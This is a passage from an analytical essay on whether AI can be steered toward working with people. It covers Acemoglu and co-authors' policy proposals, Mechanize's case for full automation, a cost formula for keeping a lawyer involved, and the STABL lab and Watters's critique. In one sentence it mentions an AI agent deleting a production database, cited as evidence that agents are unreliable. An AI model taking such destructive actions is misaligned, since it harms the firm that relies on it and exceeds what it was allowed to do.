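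The counterexamples are larger, each almost a hundred times the size of the Australian reversal. According to a September 2025 CNBC report, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said AI agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose model of excessive layoffs was discussed earlier, cite a February 2026 CNBC report that the payments company Block was laying off about 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce.

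Neither list is a representative sample. Journalists hear about a reversal when the company had publicized its automation or a union protests, but not when a firm quietly drops a trial. Executives who announce layoffs have a reason to credit AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales or earlier overhiring. If firms mostly automate by not hiring, as the payroll data suggest, most automation is never announced.

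Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a broader set of firms, drawing on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. The businesses reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This gives the essay some support, since the firms that gained most had often changed how people work rather than simply removing them. But all 58 were customers when Anthropic interviewed them, so the sample excludes businesses that had tried Claude, been disappointed and cancelled. Finding out whether such businesses are becoming more common would require choosing a few hundred firms before they automate anything and following up with them every year.

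## The plan for action and rival ways to steer AI

Unger and Narayanan hope to change AI's direction through the market, so businesses that turn away from full automation matter to their plan as well as their diagnosis. In the introduction to their essay, they describe the plan only as a "bottom-up, market-driven approach" to steering how AI develops and how people deploy it, and leave the details to the fifth section. The introduction leaves out who would act first, what they would build or buy, and how they would make money. But Unger and Narayanan do mention "compelling technical and economic reasons" to pursue collaboration now, so the plan presumably relies on firms finding collaboration profitable.

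Under this plan, a start-up can sell a white-box agent to law firms without waiting for Congress, and if nobody wants it, only the investors lose money. But employers buy most workplace software, so the plan can succeed only where employers, not just their staff, prefer an agent that keeps people involved.

Buyers also have to be able to tell the products apart. In May 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that the company wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", which Tadepalli quotes with some scorn. Any vendor can make that claim, so a law firm would need something like the test of changing a stated assumption to check it.

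Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), whose work Unger and Narayanan cite as the alternative view, put less trust in the market. In *Building pro-worker AI*, a two-page summary of their longer paper, they write that everyone has an interest in AI working well for workers but individual firms are not responsible for making that happen, and they therefore turn to government.

### Nine policies

Acemoglu and his co-authors raise several of the obstacles in this table themselves, including those to grants, prizes and licensing reform.

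| Policy | Who acts | Instrument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Federal and state governments | Purchasing, payment rules, regulation | Adoption doesn't guarantee a benefit to staff |
| AI expertise in government | Federal government | An advisory AI division for all agencies | Companies can pay experts more |
| Research grants | Science agencies | Funding for collaborative design | Most frontier research happens in companies |
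| Competition for excellence | Research and procurement agencies | Prizes in place of fixed specifications | Voters may not tolerate subsidised failures |
| Tax reform | Congress | Equal marginal taxes on labour and on equipment or software | Lost revenue, or higher taxes on investment |
| Antitrust | Competition authorities | Stricter merger review, action on predatory pricing | Smaller firms may also prefer automation |
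| Worker voice | Unions, legislators | Consultation, safety rules on surveillance | Most American workers have no union |
| Ownership of expertise | Legislators, courts | Rights over work that trains AI | It is hard to trace what a model learned from whom |
| Looser licensing | States | Wider limits on who may do a task | Established professions resist |

The first policy has the most money behind it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Federal spending on AI research was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, about a seven-hundredth of what those insurance programmes paid. If Medicare paid more for care in which doctors used a collaborative diagnostic tool, developers would have a reason to build one. The government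 would then be acting much like a large customer, so this policy could work alongside a market-driven plan.

The precedent is a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get American hospitals to adopt electronic health records. The share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade, which is good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly. But the rise in adoption does not show that the technology made doctors' and nurses' skills more valuable, and a hospital could buy an approved collaborative tool and still use it to cut staff.

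Two of the proposals don't clearly serve the aim of helping workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that Medicare could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI, and that states could let paralegals and junior tradespeople do more of what lawyers and senior tradespeople do. They themselves classify this as expertise-levelling, not pro-worker technology. Cheaper services for patients and clients would still be a good reason to do it.

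The proposal on ownership bears most directly on white-box agents. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the present state of the law to the Napster era, when people copied music before the courts had dealt with it, and they make the same complaint about firms that train AI on their own employees' work. They write that few people would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them. A right to be paid or to refuse would make process traces more expensive, but it might also make them better, since a lawyer who controls how her company uses her explanations has less reason to give bad ones.

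Stronger rules on surveillance would have a similar effect. The paper describes how Teleperformance, a call-centre company, used AI in Colombia to analyse video from cameras in employees' homes. The software marked workers as "idle" if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of people eating at their desks. A union that won limits on this surveillance would also limit the recordings a company could use to build either kind of agent. The union would need to bargain over how the company uses the recordings as well as over the cameras.

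Critics on the right doubt that governments can choose well. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up Gans's criticism of the proposal and argues that technology's effects on jobs are messy, hard to predict and the result of millions of business decisions. This is a reasonable objection to subsidising tools that officials have labelled pro-worker. It is a weaker objection to taxing labour and software equally, because legislators can stop favouring one over the other without predicting which tools will help workers. Businesses also struggle to predict these effects, but a company that guesses wrong mostly hurts itself, while a bad tax rule applies to everyone.

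Others want governments to act early or to pursue several approaches at once. *The new politics of AI* (2025), from the British think tank IPPR, argues that today's infrastructure and design decisions could be hard to reverse. It recommends public AI infrastructure and "missions", which are stated problems that AI deployment should help solve. If IPPR is right about timing, a plan that waits for disappointed customers may start too late. Brookings (2026) complains that American proposals amount to "a soup, not a plan" and sorts them into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" are broader changes. Unger and Narayanan's approach is a steer. A buffer such as better unemployment insurance would help whichever direction AI takes.

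### Persuading developers and paying experts

A cheaper option is to persuade the people who build AI. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* says that many entrepreneurs and researchers want their work to benefit society, and that better guidance on how design choices affect jobs could help them. It proposes that developers give effects on jobs the kind of attention they already give to algorithmic bias. But it is hard to know what guidance to give. If a tool's effect on jobs depends on how much more of a product people buy when its price falls, as Tadepalli argues, an engineer can't work out the effect of a contract-review tool from its design. Even if she could, her investors might want the version that cuts jobs.

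Research grants change both what developers can do and what they want to do. Acemoglu and his co-authors propose grants for research on how AI can support good decisions and learning without undermining them. These grants could pay for the costly user studies needed for research on collaboration. But industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, so many of the people who could do this research no longer depend on grants.

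Tim O'Reilly, who runs the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, starts from what people could sell in an economy full of AI. In *Human-Pilled* (O'Reilly, 2026), an essay of 29 October based on an interview and a conference talk, he accepts Sutton's "bitter lesson" about computing power. He complains that the AI laboratories study how to stop AI going rogue and their economists study job losses, but nobody there studies mechanisms that would create new economic opportunities for people.

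His own company offers an example of such a mechanism, O'Reilly Expert Intelligence, which lets an AI model answer questions from the company's body of expert knowledge. When an engineering manager at O'Reilly Media asked to hire another person, the chief technology officer had an agent examine the team's work, and the agent's analysis supported the request. He then asked what the O'Reilly experts would say. The model's answer, based on Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, was that a hire would make things worse, and that the team first needed to find out why it had so much repetitive manual work and then reorganise.

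O'Reilly takes this as evidence that human expertise gives a model focus. But it is one case, and nobody reports whether the second answer was better. It is also an odd example of economic opportunity, because the manager who asked for a colleague was told to do an audit, and the gains go to the experts and their publisher.

The main obstacle is getting people paid for what they know. O'Reilly says that models already had much of this knowledge because AI companies had "more or less pirated" his company's books. He adds that a user can type "GTD", the initials of a well-known productivity method, and the model will supply the rest. A manager could presumably type the title of Google's book and get much of the benefit free. The mechanism therefore works best for knowledge that models don't yet have, or alongside the property rights that Acemoglu and his co-authors propose. O'Reilly would need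 buyers, as Unger and Narayanan do, but his buyers would pay people for their knowledge, whereas a collaborative agent does not by itself provide that payment.

### Mechanize and the case against steering

All these proposals assume that somebody can steer AI. Mechanize, a company dedicated to automating the whole economy, denies this. Unger and Narayanan link to the company's website as an example of the automation paradigm. Mechanize's founders set out their full argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which compares humanity to a stream that runs into a valley and reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

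Barnett and his co-authors begin with inventions that several people made at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Separate civilisations also converged. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a professional army in a society that had developed apart from his own for over 10,000 years. Barnett and his co-authors infer that a technology arrives soon after its prerequisites do, regardless of who tries to prevent it.

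They argue that countries can give up a technology when something else does the job about as well. This is how they explain nuclear power, an apparent counterexample. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear plants, but coal, oil and gas also produce electricity. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it.

They then argue that nothing can replace full automation either. Somebody using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a company that makes a thousand robot cleaners can clean a thousand rooms with nobody in them. However good an assistant is, it can never produce more than people have time to supervise, so firms and countries that remove the people will grow faster than those that keep them. Evidence since then has made this argument harder to dismiss. At Anthropic, the time people have for reading already limits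 how much they can check, and in October 2026 a Claude model found a major algorithm with no human input.

Barnett and his co-authors also think that people should want full automation. In their view, it would bring material abundance and speed up invention, including cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. If society instead spent a decade preserving jobs, they think people would die of diseases that an automated economy would have learned to cure.

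The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because simultaneous discovery is evidence about what people invent, and much less about how they use it. Barnett and his co-authors include the wheel among inventions that distant civilisations developed independently. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but did not build carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. The same invention was used very differently because conditions differed. People can change some of the conditions that affect how AI is used, such as taxes, liability and the available training data.

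The theory is also hard to refute. Barnett and his co-authors call human cloning a "genuine counterexample", then explain that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. By that standard, a society could steer a technology for thirty years without providing evidence against the theory.

Barnett and his co-authors concede that AI will augment people in the short run, and that delay and regulation may be possible. So their disagreement with Unger and Narayanan is mostly about the long run, and a collaborative agent could be worth building even if it became obsolete in 2045. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, argues that "differential" development, speeding up some technologies relative to others, is achievable. Barnett and his co-authors can hardly object to the principle, since they end their essay by recruiting engineers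 to make full automation come sooner. If effort can change when a technology arrives, it can probably also change the order in which technologies arrive.

The case that automation is desirable has a large gap, because Barnett and his co-authors do not explain how people without wages would get a share of the abundance. Brynjolfsson worried that they would have no power to insist on one. Curing a disease also does not obviously require automating lawyers and cleaners, though a bigger economy would pay for more research.

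### If automation is more profitable

The rooms and robots leave a difficulty for any market-driven plan. If a firm makes more money without the person, no customer has a reason to buy the collaborative product. The condition for keeping her is simple enough to write down. Suppose that an agent working alone makes a serious mistake in a share p of contracts, and an agent working with a lawyer does so in a share q. Each mistake costs the firm L dollars, and the lawyer's time costs c dollars per contract. If the agent costs the same either way, it pays to keep her when

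(p − q) × L > c

With invented figures of p = 5%, q = 2% and c = $100, the lawyer is worth paying for if a mistake costs more than $3,333. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Cost of a mistake above which she pays for herself |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $3,333 |
| Better design cuts the pair's mistakes to 1% | $2,500 |
| Tax reform takes $20 off the cost of her time | $2,667 |
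| The firm bears only half the damage | $6,667 |
| A better model makes mistakes in 1% of contracts alone and 0.5% with her | $20,000 |

If Unger and Narayanan's research agenda succeeds, it would lower the threshold as in the second row, and Acemoglu and his co-authors' tax reform would lower it as in the third. The fourth row is a reason for liability rules, because a firm that can leave its clients with half the damage has less reason to prevent it. The last row illustrates Mechanize's case, because better models leave the lawyer with fewer mistakes to prevent. If q is no lower than p, she never pays for herself by preventing mistakes, however expensive they are. In the pooled experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so a seller would have to start with the kinds of work where a person and an agent together beat the agent alone.

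Narayanan replies, in the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published in July, that agents are still too unreliable. He says companies that rushed to automate are discovering limits, costs and legal liabilities, as when an agent deletes a production database. He thinks that, for the time being, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes situations, or run without a person. This fits the formula, since high stakes mean a large L. But he says collaboration will be more successful "for now", and he hopes reliability will improve and make automation easier. If that happens, this part of the economic case will no longer hold.

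He has another reply that depends less on mistakes. He divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it, and estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the work even before coding agents. An agent that did all the execution for free would leave the other two-thirds untouched. To save on the rest, a firm would have to help people understand customers, plan, test and take responsibility for the result, and collaborative agents might sell well for that work. This reply holds only until agents can do those things alone, which could take much longer because it is harder to score a plan than to check whether code passes a test.

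Neither reply deals with losses that fall on other firms, which drive the excessive layoffs in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. *Who's Driving your AI Transformation?* warns managers about the same mechanism, saying that their rate of automation "is not entirely your decision". A better collaborative product helps here only if it is more profitable for each firm separately. Otherwise, firms would need a common tax or rule, which a market-driven plan cannot supply.

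The plan looks workable for high-stakes tasks in which people have been shown to catch the agent's errors, and for work where nobody can yet say what a correct result is. For routine customer service, it probably won't succeed without help from policy.

### STABL

Narayanan's next project focuses more on the institutions around AI than on the design of agents. On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Unger did not sign the announcement.

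The founders state four theses. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits. They expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want many defences against AI's risks, with more attention to resilience, which they call the most neglected part.

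They chart these views on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who believe that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle take only the potential seriously. People at the other extreme take only the bottlenecks seriously, treating existing professions and rules as fixed and insisting that technology fit around them. STABL wants to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, it would accept that clinical trials limit how fast AI can produce cures, then ask how to make the trials faster. This also answers Mechanize, since an automated laboratory would still have to wait for the trials.

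STABL could supply evidence missing from the October agenda. Its founders plan to study labour market disruption and measure specific benefits and harms of AI adoption. They also want to use long, open-ended tasks to test whether AI can automate AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If a later model's papers pass expert review, the period in which collaborative agents are useful may be short, and Unger and Narayanan would want to know that early.

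The two projects are in some tension, though. The founders criticise people who would mould technology to existing professions, and a hostile reader could say that white-box agents for lawyers and doctors do just that. Unger and Narayanan would probably answer that they want to extend what professionals can do and don't aim to preserve every task. The STABL announcement supports that answer, because it lists resistance to self-driving cars, which replace drivers completely, as an example of obstructing progress.

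### Watters and the word "normal"

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the education writer Audrey Watters attacked the framework's name in a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). Watters asks how Narayanan and Kapoor moved from calling much of AI "snake oil" to calling it normal, and suggests that society may have got used to the deception. Watters accepts that they chose the word to resist hype about superintelligence, but objects that it also presents technology as moving in one inevitable direction, called progress. Watters argues that people should examine AI in terms of power.

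Part of this criticism doesn't apply, because neither the 2025 paper nor the October essay treats AI's direction as inevitable. Watters's flat denial that AI works as advertised is also hard to defend in a year when AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics.

None of these critics was responding to the October essay. Watters was responding to the 2025 paper, and adds that "maybe Narayanan and Kapoor are on to something different these days". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, criticises the same paper from the opposite side, arguing that AI is too dangerous to call normal. Mechanize published its case a year before the essay, and Drago was answering Mechanize. AEI, Gans and Tadepalli address Acemoglu and his co-authors, while O'Reilly addresses the AI laboratories. Since none of them discusses the four engineering problems, their objections apply to the essay only where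 it shares an assumption with the work they criticise.

Watters's point about power does apply. The talk draws on *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble's study of the automation of American industry after the war. Noble argued that engineers learn to anticipate what those in power want. His main case was the machine tool. One early method of automating it recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, while another, numerical control, ran on programs that engineers wrote away from the shop floor. Noble argued that managers favoured numerical control partly because it gave them more power over the machinists. If he was right, the direction of that technology was a choice, as Unger and Narayanan say of AI, but employers made it. A market-driven plan depends on employers as its customers.
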